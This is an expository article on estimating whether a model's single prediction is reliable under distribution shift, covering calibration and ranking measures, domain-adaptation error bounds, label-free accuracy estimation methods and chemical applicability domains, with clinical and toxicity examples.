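# When to trust a model on a single input: per-example reliability estimates under distribution shift

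## What it means to trust one prediction

Per-example reliability estimation means estimating how likely a trained model's answer to a single input is to be correct, before anyone knows the right answer. These estimates matter most when the model is used on data unlike its training data, such as data from a new hospital or a new camera. Developers usually report a model's average accuracy on held-out examples. That average may fall on the new data, and even if it doesn't, it can't identify which answers are wrong. The subject has several names, including selective prediction, failure detection and learning with a reject option.

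Hospitals face this problem daily. Epic Systems sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. By August 2025, 731 US hospitals were using its second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated that version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to raise an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A score of 30 would therefore trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Depending on the site, between 13% and 26% of the patients above these thresholds had sepsis, and staff had to work out which ones. All four sites had fine-tuned the model on their own past patients, so the study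 doesn't show how well it would have performed without fine-tuning.

### How the new population can differ

The source domain is the population the training data came from, and the target domain is the population the model is used on. Distribution shift is any difference between these domains in the inputs, the labels (the correct answers), or the relation between inputs and labels.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ in age, sex or background. A model moved from an urban hospital to a rural one receives some kinds of patient more often and others less often, but the correct label for each patient doesn't change.

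Concept shift is a change in the correct label for the same input. One well-known model for predicting which pneumonia patients were in danger rated patients with asthma as low-risk, contrary to the medical literature. Doctors had been treating those patients more aggressively, and the treatment worked. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) locates the weak point in the policy for admitting patients to intensive care. Move the model to a hospital with a different policy and an identical patient record can have a different outcome. (Terminology is a mess here: *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* uses "label shift" for this case, a name that elsewhere usually means a change in how common each label is.)

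Moving a model to a new setting tends to change the inputs, the frequency of each label and the way labels are assigned all at once. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and tested them on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and vice versa. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Mount Sinai's patients were about 16 years older on average. The labels came from two different programs that read radiologists' reports, so the same image might well have received one label at Mount Sinai and another at the NIH.

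### The probability that this answer is right

Write f(x) for the model's answer to an input x, and Y for the correct label. The per-example reliability is

r(x) = P( f(x) = Y | x ),

the probability that the answer is correct given what is known about this input. Any single answer is either right or wrong, so a value of 0.9 describes a group of similar cases, nine in ten of which the model gets right (which cases count as similar is a choice, and conformal prediction brings that choice into the open).

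In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) ran five extra networks alongside a commercial detector of brain bleeds and counted how many agreed with it on each of 2,919 scans. The detector was right on 80% of the scans overall. Where all five networks agreed with it, it was right on 1,479 of 1,617, or 91%. Where at least one disagreed, it was right on 848 of 1,302, or 65%. The agreement count therefore sorts scans into groups with quite different reliability. But it gives a radiologist no way to tell the 1,479 correct results from the 138 on which the detector and all five networks made the same mistake. Those 138 scans mostly showed very faint bleeds or features that closely resemble a bleed.

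Average accuracy is the average of r(x) over the population the model is used on, so it can change even when r(x) stays the same for every input. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of images from fixed X-ray machines and 60% of images from portable ones. In a source domain where 80% of images come from fixed machines, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 88%. In a target domain where 20% do, it is 67%. This is pure covariate shift, and a user who knew r(x) for each image could keep relying on those values. Under concept shift, r(x) itself changes, so values that were correct in the source domain can be wrong in the target domain.

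A model with lower average accuracy can even be the better choice if its failures are predictable. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (*PredictaBoard*, 2025) compare two imaginary driving systems. One detects every pedestrian by day but often fails at night. The other is more accurate overall, but its failures follow no pattern. They consider the first system safer because a human driver can take over at dusk.

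### Ranking and calibration

In practice nobody knows r(x), so methods produce a reliability score instead. This is any number computed without the true label that is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely correct. The most common score is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer.

A user who has time to double-check a fifth of the answers needs a score that ranks them well, with the wrong answers near the bottom. To decide whether a 10% risk of error is acceptable, a user needs a calibrated score, meaning that about 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are right. Here are ten invented predictions, sorted by confidence.

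| Prediction | Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right |
| 2 | 0.95 | right |
| 3 | 0.92 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.90 | right |
| 5 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.74 | right |
| 7 | 0.70 | wrong |
| 8 | 0.66 | right |
| 9 | 0.60 | wrong |
| 10 | 0.55 | wrong |

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs. Prediction 3 is wrong and outranks four right answers, and prediction 7 is wrong and outranks one. The other 19 pairs are correctly ordered, so the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

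For calibration the usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The recipe is to sort predictions into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |share right − average confidence|,

where n is the number of predictions in a group and N the total. Take the top five and the bottom five as the groups. The top five have an average confidence of 0.92 and four of them are right, a gap of 0.12. The bottom five average 0.65 with two right, a gap of 0.25. The ECE is half of each, 0.185, and in both groups the model is overconfident. The result depends on the grouping. With ten groups of one prediction each, the same table gives 0.37, because a lone answer is right or wrong and no confidence short of 0 or 1 can match it.

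A score can do well on one measure and be useless on the other. If all ten predictions get a confidence of 0.60, which is the overall accuracy, the ECE is zero but the AUROC is only 0.5. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) includes this trick as a warning against relying on calibration alone. Calibration can also improve without affecting the AUROC. Subtracting 0.12 from each of the top five confidences and 0.25 from each of the bottom five closes the gaps in both groups but leaves the predictions in the same order.

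Distribution shift can damage ranking and calibration to very different degrees. Zech and colleagues measured ranking by AUROC, the chance that an X-ray with pneumonia scores above one without. The Mount Sinai network's AUROC fell from 0.80 on new images from its own hospital to 0.72 at the NIH, which is a real loss but leaves a usable ranking. Its calibration was ruined, with a slope of 0.047 on a plot of predicted against observed risk, where the slope should be 1. For a network trained at the NIH and tested at Mount Sinai, the slope was 10.4. But ranking does not always hold up better than calibration. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version of the Epic sepsis model found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

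Calibration is also easier to repair than ranking, given labels. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model for images of the digestive tract had an ECE of 0.172 on shifted data. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a single constant, reduced the ECE to 0.036. The AUROC necessarily stayed at 0.723. But fitting the constant required labelled cases from the shifted data, which most users lack.

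### Answering some inputs and refusing others

A selective classifier answers some inputs and abstains on the rest. In the simplest version, it answers when the reliability score reaches a threshold. Two numbers describe its behaviour: the answer rate, or the share of inputs it answers, and the error rate among those answers. Many papers call the answer rate "coverage", but that word has another meaning in conformal prediction.

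Without any threshold the model in the table answers everything and gets 40% wrong. With a threshold of 0.65 it answers eight inputs and gets two wrong, for an answer rate of 80% and an error rate of 25%. A threshold of 0.80 leaves five answers and one error: 50% and 20%. It would be natural to expect a stricter threshold to keep helping, but at 0.91 only three answers remain, one of them is the confident mistake, and the error rate goes up to 33%. (If no input passes, the error rate is undefined. It is not zero.)

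The share of inputs that must go without a prediction to keep errors low varies a lot by task. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, a 2026 study of intensive-care patients, set thresholds with a statistical guarantee on the error rate. With errors held to 10%, the models could predict whether a patient would die in 86–97% of cases. The main model could predict whether a patient would have a long stay in only about 15% of cases, even with a looser error limit of 20%. Such guarantees apply to the error rate across a population. Gogulapati (2026) states explicitly in *ShiftGuard* that a certified threshold guarantees nothing about an individual image, and nothing under arbitrary distribution shift.

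C. K. Chow studied optimal character recognition in 1957 and in 1970 set out the trade-off between errors and refusals. Dalitz's *kNN Confidence and Rejection* describes Chow's rule as refusing an input when the probability of the chosen class falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on the penalties for errors and refusals. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a refusal has a penalty of c, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − r(x), where r(x) is the probability that the answer is correct. The model should therefore answer whenever r(x) is at least 1 − c. Chow assumed that the probabilities were known, and most of the difficulty under distribution shift arises because they are not.

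In 1992, Leonard, Kramer and Ungar made an early attempt to avoid that assumption with their "validity index" network. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, credit them with two recurring principles. The density principle is to trust a prediction if the training data contain enough similar inputs. The local-fit principle is to trust it if the model does well on the most similar training inputs. Their patent on the same design, *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*, adds extra outputs to an ordinary network, one for the amount of training data near the input and the others for the expected size of the error there. The inventors wanted both kinds of output because a network can fit badly in one region without much effect on its overall error.

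### What a method may use

Methods differ in what they need, and a good method is no help to a user who lacks one of its ingredients. In deployment the possible ingredients are these:

- The trained model. Some users can inspect its weights and internal signals, others see only the final answer. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, note that nearly all techniques for real-time monitoring need access to the training data, the weights or intermediate outputs, and that commercial radiology products typically come closed. Their five extra networks get around this, at the price of a labelled set of brain scans to train them on.
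- The training data. Both of the 1992 principles depend on them, at least in summary form. A hospital that buys a closed product does not get them.
- Unlabelled inputs from the target domain. With a single input, a method can only compare it with what the model saw in training. With a batch, it can also estimate how the two populations differ, and some methods retrain or reweight the model on that basis. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) draws the line between such methods and those that must prepare a model for shifts in advance, with no sample from the place where it will work.
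- A few labels from the target domain. These are rare, and they come late. In radiology, Fang and colleagues point out, specialists have to label scans by hand, so most checks look back at a small subset of past cases.

No batch of unlabelled inputs, however large, can reveal a shift that changes the correct answers but leaves the inputs looking just as they did before. Detecting such a shift takes labels, so a method without target labels has to assume that it has not happened. Even with labels, correcting for the shift can leave the system answering far fewer inputs. In experiments with this kind of shift in *Available Guardrails* (2026), recalibrating with fresh labels at a shift severity of 5% brought the share of correct decisions among those accepted back to 0.913, but roughly halved the answer rate. At 10%, the recalibrated system refused every input.

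## Why the distance between two domains says little about one example

A batch of unlabelled inputs from the target domain is enough to measure, at least roughly, how far that domain lies from the source. Learning theorists use such distances to limit how often a model can be wrong in the new domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known limit of this kind. It concerns a model h that sorts inputs into two classes and belongs to some set H of candidate models, such as all linear classifiers:

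ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the model's error rates in the source and target domains. A developer can measure the source error on held-out labelled data.

The second term is half the HΔH-divergence. Any two models in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and the term equals the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs. If the pair with the largest gap disagrees on 5% of source inputs and 35% of target inputs, the term is 0.30.

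The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in H could achieve. A small λ means that one model in H would do well in both domains, so their labels are compatible.

The proof compares h with h*, the model that achieves λ. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the target is at most their rate in the source plus half the divergence. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at a rate no higher than the sum of their source errors. Adding these bounds shows that h's target error is at most its source error plus half the divergence plus λ, which is the sum of h*'s source and target errors.

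An engineer can estimate the divergence without task labels by marking every source input 0 and every target input 1 and training a classifier to tell them apart. The estimate is 2 × (1 − the sum of its two error rates), where the error rates are the share of source inputs classified as target and the share of target inputs classified as source. The estimate is 0 if the classifier can only guess, because its error rates then add up to 1, and 2 if it makes no errors. Strictly, the classifier has to come from the set of disagreement patterns between pairs of models in H, but finding the best one is usually intractable, so engineers use an approximation. The bound also includes a large allowance for sampling error. For linear classifiers on nine features, with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each domain, this allowance is 0.57 at 95% confidence.

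λ cannot be estimated without target labels, because it includes an error rate in the target domain. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the distance is tiny and the model fails almost completely. The inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points are the source domain and all have label 0, while the even-numbered points are the target domain and all have label 1. H contains the models that predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The points are so finely interleaved that any interval holds nearly the same share of each domain, so the divergence is close to 0. The example also counts as covariate shift, since no input changes its label. Yet the best model for the source predicts 0 everywhere and is wrong on almost all of the target domain. Here λ is close to 1, but an engineer who saw only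 the unlabelled points could not know this. The paper also proves that, without target labels, no learning algorithm can guarantee success from covariate shift combined with only a small divergence or only a small λ.

### Two groups and one average

The most favourable case is a pure covariate shift, like the earlier one from fixed to portable X-ray machines. Here the model's accuracy within each of two groups stays the same, and only the sizes of the groups change.

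| Group | Share of source | Share of target | Model is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 98% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 50% |

Accuracy in the source domain is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 93.2%. In the target domain it is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 74%. The total variation distance between two domains is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. If the inputs within each group look the same in both domains, that set is group B, with 10% in one domain and 50% in the other, and the distance is 0.4. (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues use a version that is twice as large.)

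No input has a reliability of 74%. For someone who knows only which group an input belongs to, r(x) is either 0.98 or 0.50. A user who took the target accuracy as the reliability of each answer would trust the answers on A too little and those on B too much, by 24 points in both cases. Someone who knew the groups could refuse every input from B and answer the other half with an error rate of 2%. Ranking the target answers by group gives an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.5 for a single score of 0.74. (The group figures are averages as well. Group B might consist of one kind of input that the model always gets right and another that it always gets wrong.)

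The distance doesn't even determine average accuracy. Accuracy fell by 19.2 points, which is the fraction of the population that moved from A to B (0.4) times the 48-point gap in accuracy between the two groups. The distance gives only the first factor. If the model had been equally accurate on both groups, accuracy would not have changed, even at the same distance. If the two domains were swapped, the distance would still be 0.4, but accuracy would rise from 74% to 93.2%.

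Shifts that reduce a model's error are not unusual. In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) created 292 shifts by splitting three tables of income, credit and health data on one feature at a time. The change in the model's error ranged from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 21.

An irrelevant feature can push the distance between two domains to its maximum. Suppose every source image has "2025" stamped in one corner, every target image has "2026" there, and the model ignores the corner. The set of images stamped "2026" has probability 0 in the source and 1 in the target, so the total variation distance is 1. But the model gives the same answers it would have given without the stamp, so its accuracy and the reliability of each answer are unchanged.

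Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues designed the HΔH-divergence partly to avoid this problem. Total variation counts every difference between the domains, while their measure counts only differences that can make two models in H disagree. If no model in H can read the stamp, the stamp adds nothing to the divergence. But a large neural network can read it, so a set of such networks contains pairs that disagree on the 2026 images and nowhere else. Half the divergence is then 1, and the bound allows an error rate above 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, show the same thing with linear classifiers that separate circles from squares. If any line splits source from target, the bound is uninformative, however well the classifier does. They judge such bounds to be usually uninformative in practice, because the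 bounds have to hold for every model in H, not just the one in use.

### Estimating target accuracy without labels

Many researchers therefore try to estimate the target accuracy itself rather than the worst case. The oldest approach reweights labelled source examples by their density ratio, which is how much more common an input is in the target than in the source. In the two-group example, the ratio is 5/9 for A and 5 for B, and the reweighted accuracy is 0.9 × 5/9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.50 = 74%, which matches the true target accuracy. But this calculation requires the accuracy for each group, and those two accuracies are more useful than the total to someone relying on a single answer.

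Reweighting assumes covariate shift, and some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if they also determine how the target labels depend on the inputs. In their example, the same data are consistent with both covariate shift and a shift in which the frequency of each label changes but the distribution of inputs within each label does not. The two shifts imply different error rates, so no method can estimate the error correctly under both.

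Average thresholded confidence is a very simple method for estimating a model's accuracy on target data. It uses labelled source data to find the confidence threshold for which the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of target predictions above the same threshold is the estimate of target accuracy. In the original tests, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

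In the earlier example of ten invented predictions, confidences range from 0.98 down to 0.55, and six predictions are right. Six have confidence above the threshold of 0.72, so the method estimates 60% accuracy, which is exact. But one of those six, the confident mistake at 0.92, is wrong, and one of the four below the threshold, at 0.66, is right. The estimate is still exact because these two errors cancel, but using the threshold to judge each prediction would get two of the ten wrong.

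The method chooses the threshold so that, on the source data, the number of predictions above it equals the number of right answers. There must then be as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it, so the two kinds of error cancel. The estimate is exact in the target domain if these two counts match again, even if both are large. Suppose a model gets 74 of 100 target inputs right. If all 26 wrong answers lie above the threshold and 26 right answers lie below it, the estimate is exactly 74%, but the verdict is wrong on 52 of the 100 inputs.

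### Agreement between models

Another family of methods uses a second model in place of the missing labels. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that a network's expected error equals the expected rate at which two independently trained networks disagree, provided the networks as a group are calibrated. Suppose that, on one kind of input, 70% of networks answer "cat" and 30% answer "dog". If the group is calibrated, 70% of those inputs are cats and 30% are dogs. A randomly chosen network is then wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and two randomly chosen networks disagree with the same probability.

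Everything depends on the calibration. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) restates the result and describes how a measure of miscalibration limits the gap between error and disagreement. Measuring calibration in the target domain takes target labels, though, which is what the method was supposed to do without. And even when the averages match, single inputs need not. Two networks that make the same mistake agree, as the commercial brain-bleed detector and its five companions did on 138 scans. Two networks that disagree may include one that is right. (Some methods do use disagreement between classifiers to flag single inputs, and they need different assumptions.)

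In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to estimate a network's accuracy in the target domain without calibration. They plotted the target accuracy of hundreds of trained networks against their source accuracy. On many benchmarks, after a standard rescaling of the axes, the points fall almost exactly on a straight line. They then plotted how often pairs of networks agree, which requires no labels, and found nearly the same line. So one can fit a line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy. On their satellite images, the agreement line predicts that a network with 60% accuracy in the source will have 55% in the target. The accuracy line, which requires labels, predicts 53%.

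Where the line held, the estimates were off by at most 2 points on average. It did not hold for cancer tissue from different hospitals or for photographs from wildlife cameras, but the agreement rates scattered there too, which is a useful warning sign that requires no labels. The method needs a collection of networks, and the match between the two lines seems to be specific to neural networks, which the work does not fully explain. A network's position on the line also describes only its average accuracy, not its reliability on a single input.

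Rosenfeld and Garg's 2023 method also bounds the target error, but requires less than the HΔH-divergence does. It trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the model in use on source inputs and to disagree with it as often as possible on target inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is the critic's disagreement rate in the target minus its rate in the source. If the critic's labels were all correct, the model's error would rise by exactly this amount from source to target. The bound is therefore the source error plus the discrepancy, with an allowance for sampling. Its one assumption is that the model's true error rises no more from source to target than its disagreement with the worst critic that training can find.

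They tested this on 11 image benchmarks. The table below shows the results for models that had not been trained to make the two domains look alike. The middle column is the average gap between predicted and true error, and the last is the share of shifts where the true error was at or below the prediction.

| Method | Average gap | Prediction not too optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% |
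| Discrepancy, using the model's internal features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Discrepancy, using the model's raw outputs | 15.0 points | 98.9% |
| The same without the sampling allowance | 8.3 points | 75.6% |

Thresholded confidence was closer on average but overestimated accuracy on seven shifts in ten. The estimates compared also tended to overstate accuracy more as the true accuracy fell. The discrepancy bound is less reliable for models trained to make source and target hard to tell apart, because that training also makes it hard for a critic to behave differently in the two domains. For these models, the version of the bound that uses raw outputs held on only 75% of shifts.

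Rosenfeld and Garg criticize earlier estimates as good on average but untrustworthy "pointwise", where a point is a whole target domain. An average over many domains can hide a bad estimate for one of them, and an average over one domain doesn't show which answers within it are wrong. Their bound fixes the first problem, with some loss of precision, but was not meant to address the second.

### How good the estimates were in 2026

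These methods have improved modestly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, point out that agreement can rise while predictions are consistently wrong, and that confidence also stops tracking accuracy under shift. Their method, FRAP, blends the predictions of the model under test with those of CLIP, a general model trained on a huge collection of captioned images. It scores each answer by how well it fits the blend, then estimates the error rate by counting the scores below a threshold. Across shifted versions of ten image datasets, its estimates were off by 6.53 points on average, compared with 6.72 for the next-best method. With a different general model in place of CLIP, FRAP's estimates were off by 7.32 points on average, which is worse than the runner-up.

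Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger evaluation in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, with 6,572 test settings across six tasks, most of them medical. Their tool, MOVAL, adjusts confidence separately for each class, because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. It then averages several kinds of confidence score. For classification, its accuracy estimates were off by 3.09 points on average, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method.

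Accuracy is easier to estimate than precision, the share of a class's positive predictions that are correct. The tool estimates both. Precision is the closest of its classification measures to what a patient with a positive result wants to know, but the estimates were off by 24 points on average. Even the accuracy estimates were poor in an artificial test on only the two rarest of ten classes. Adjusting each class separately reduced the error from 27 points to 21.7, which is still too large to be useful.

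When the task is to outline an organ or a lesion, MOVAL does estimate the quality of the outline on each scan, and its estimates track the true quality better than those of older methods. But that quality is a summary over a great many pixels, so errors on single pixels can cancel, just as errors on single patients cancel in an accuracy figure. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues state that MOVAL's estimates come with no guarantee for any one prediction. They designed it for changes of scanner or protocol, and advise users to check that the patient population and the meaning of the labels have stayed the same.

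Entropic projection alignment, the method that Amoukou and colleagues tested on their 292 shifts, is a recent version of the reweighting approach. It avoids estimating density ratios, which is hard, and instead finds the smallest change to the weights of the source examples that makes chosen summary statistics match the target. Matching the mean alone can achieve nothing, because values of −1 and +1 have the same mean as values of −2 and +2. The method therefore sorts each feature, and the model's own predictions, into ten bins and matches the share of examples in each bin. One of the paper's worked cases is essentially the two-group example, where matching the share of a single subgroup is enough if the error rate is about constant within the subgroup and about constant outside it.

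On the 292 shifts, the estimated error was off by 0.7 to 1.4 points, depending on how much the shift hurt the model's performance. Error here means the gap between the predicted probability and the true label, so these figures aren't comparable with those for images. On US census data from different states and years, the estimate was off by 5.5 points in one band of severe shifts, while the alternatives were off by 16 to 19. Amoukou and colleagues state that if λ is large, neither their method nor any other reweighting method can be expected to work.

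Theory has tightened the bound, but it still limits the error rate over the whole target domain rather than the error on one example. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, starts from a version of the classic bound that measures distance only for the model in use. That bound adds together the model's source error, the distance and λ, the lowest combined source and target error of any model in H. A well-trained model's source error is about the lowest that any model in H can reach, but λ already includes the source error of one model in H, so the bound counts source error twice. Stavropoulos removes the first count by training the model so that, on the source data, it disagrees with each candidate f in H at most ε more often than f is wrong. In the target domain, that limit on disagreement rises by at most the distance. When f is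 the candidate that achieves λ, the model is wrong in the target domain only where f is wrong or the two disagree, so its error rate there is at most λ plus the distance plus ε.

With a best source error of 5%, a λ of 12% and a distance of 8%, the old limit is 25% and the new one is 20%, plus ε. The gain is at most half of the old limit, because the best source error is never larger than λ. The new limit still includes λ, which can't be measured without target labels.

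### What the global measures are good for

A hospital deciding whether to switch a model on makes one decision for all its patients, so an average is the right measure. If the hospital requires 90% accuracy and the estimate is 74%, it should not launch the model as it stands. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues intend MOVAL for this use, as a supplement to ordinary validation. Stavropoulos's framework formalises the same choice by letting the learning algorithm reject a target population outright when it cannot certify a model for that population.

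Alarms are another good use. Amoukou and colleagues tested how often their method detected shifts that increased the error. Across the 292 shifts, it caught 76.5% of the harmful ones and raised false alarms on 5.6% of the harmless ones. Weights from an ordinary classifier trained to tell source from target caught 75.7% of the harmful shifts but raised false alarms on 17.1% of the harmless ones. The higher false alarm rate is roughly what one would expect from the stamped images, since an easily detected difference can be harmless.

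The evidence favours getting labels for retraining. When Amoukou and colleagues used their weights to correct the original models, performance improved by 6% to 18% under shifts that changed both inputs and labels. The same correction with labelled target data improved it by 37% to 50%.

Measuring accuracy also takes fewer labels than the literature on label-free methods might suggest. A random sample of about 40 labelled target inputs gives an accuracy estimate with an average error no worse than FRAP's 6.5 points, and about 170 are enough to match MOVAL's 3.1. This holds for any kind of shift and needs no assumption about λ. Label-free methods are still better where labels arrive months late, as with loans that have yet to be repaid, or where the population changes from week to week and needs constant monitoring. For such monitoring, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*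 (2026) cautions that most of these methods come from studies that assume where the change originates, whereas in a live system the population can change at the same moment as a sensor or a data feed breaks.

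## Distance from the training data: predicting the toxicity of new molecules

One can also measure how far each input is from the training data, which gives every input its own score. Chemists have done this for more than twenty years. They use quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) models, which predict a molecule's properties from its structure. They call the region of chemistry in which they trust a model's predictions the model's applicability domain.

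The idea entered international regulation in 2004, when the OECD's mostly wealthy member countries agreed on how to validate such models. Under the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), a model should come with a defined endpoint (the property it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, measures of fit and predictive performance, and, if possible, a mechanistic interpretation.

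Those principles apply to models. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) added principles for single predictions, because a valid model can still produce an invalid result. Slides from a webinar hosted by ASCCT, a toxicology society, list four: the input is correct, the substance is within the applicability domain, the prediction is reliable, and the outcome is fit for its purpose. The list separates domain membership from reliability, so a molecule can be inside the domain and still have an unreliable prediction. *Applicability domain* (Hanser, Barber and colleagues, 2016) had proposed a similar separation, into confidence in the model, in the prediction and in the decision.

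Applicability domains are based on the density principle, under which we trust a prediction only if the training data contains enough similar inputs. Where training examples are few, a model can fit badly without raising its average error much, and a test set from the same source would hardly reveal this because it also has few examples there. Applying the principle requires the training inputs and a measure of similarity, but no labels from the target domain and often no access to the model.

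### Four measures of distance

Most chemists start with the new molecule's nearest neighbour in the training data. They describe each molecule by a fingerprint, a list of numbers that encodes its structure. In the simplest kind, each position is 1 if the molecule has a particular structural feature and 0 if it doesn't. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. Here are two invented fingerprints with eight positions.

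| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Molecule B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two molecules share three features (1, 4 and 6) and have five between them (1, 2, 4, 6 and 7), so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Features that both molecules lack don't count. Real fingerprints often have a thousand or more positions, most of them 0, so if shared absences counted, almost any two molecules would look alike. A new molecule's similarity to the training set is usually its highest Tanimoto similarity to any molecule in it.

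Leverage measures how far a molecule lies from the centre of the training data, relative to how widely the data spread in that direction:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here x is the list of the new molecule's descriptors, such as its weight or solubility, each measured from the training average, and X is the table of the same descriptors for the training molecules. Suppose there are 100 training molecules and two uncorrelated descriptors, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The matrix XᵀX then has 100 × 2² = 400 and 100 × 0.5² = 25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A molecule 2 units from the average along the first descriptor has a leverage of 4/400 = 0.01. The same distance along the second descriptor gives a leverage of 4/25 = 0.16, because the training data vary less in that direction.

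Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025) show in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* that formulas of this form give the uncertainty of a linear model's prediction and, under some approximations, that of a neural network. The result still has to be multiplied by a constant, which users calibrate on labelled data. The paper also notes that the formula's result depends on where the training inputs lie and hardly at all on their labels.

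The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A molecule inside the hull counts as within the domain. This works badly with many descriptors, because the number of points needed to fill out the hull grows exponentially with the number of descriptors. With 1,000 training molecules and 1,000 independent, continuous descriptors, a new molecule from the same population has a 99.8% chance of lying within the training range on any one descriptor, but only a 14% chance of doing so on all of them. The hull lies within these ranges, so it would exclude at least 86% of new molecules from that population.

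Leverage and the convex hull also treat a gap in the middle of the data as safe. If the training molecules form a ring, a molecule at its centre has a leverage of zero and lies inside the hull, though nothing in the training data resembles it. Kernel density estimation avoids this. It places a small smooth bump, K, on each of the n training points and averages them:

density at x = (1/n) Σ K(x − xᵢ)

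The density is low in the gap because no bump reaches it. The user has to choose the width of the bumps, and this method also has too little data when there are very many descriptors.

### Toxicity by quarter

Strømme, de Sá and Ascher (2026), in *ToxLens*, measured how much a molecule's similarity to the training data matters for predicting its toxicity. Their neural network predicts 11 endpoints. These include whether a molecule causes mutations in bacteria (the Ames test), whether it blocks the hERG potassium channel in the heart, and the results of eight laboratory assays of how cells respond.

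A random split would have put molecules very similar to the training molecules into the test set. Strømme and colleagues therefore thinned out near-duplicates, grouped the remaining molecules into clusters of related structures, and assigned each whole cluster to training, validation or testing. The median test molecule had a similarity of 0.47 to its nearest training molecule, compared with 0.73 under a random split.

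They sorted the 2,970 test molecules by this similarity and divided them into quarters. From the most distant quarter to the most similar, the mean AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.86, and the mean calibration error fell from 0.13 to 0.08. AUROC here measures how well the model ranks molecules by toxicity, not how well any score ranks its answers by reliability. The density principle holds on average, but the trend is much less regular for single endpoints, as this selection of AUROCs shows.

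| Endpoint | Most distant quarter | Second | Third | Most similar quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames (mutations) | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| hERG (heart channel) | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| NR-ER (oestrogen receptor) | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
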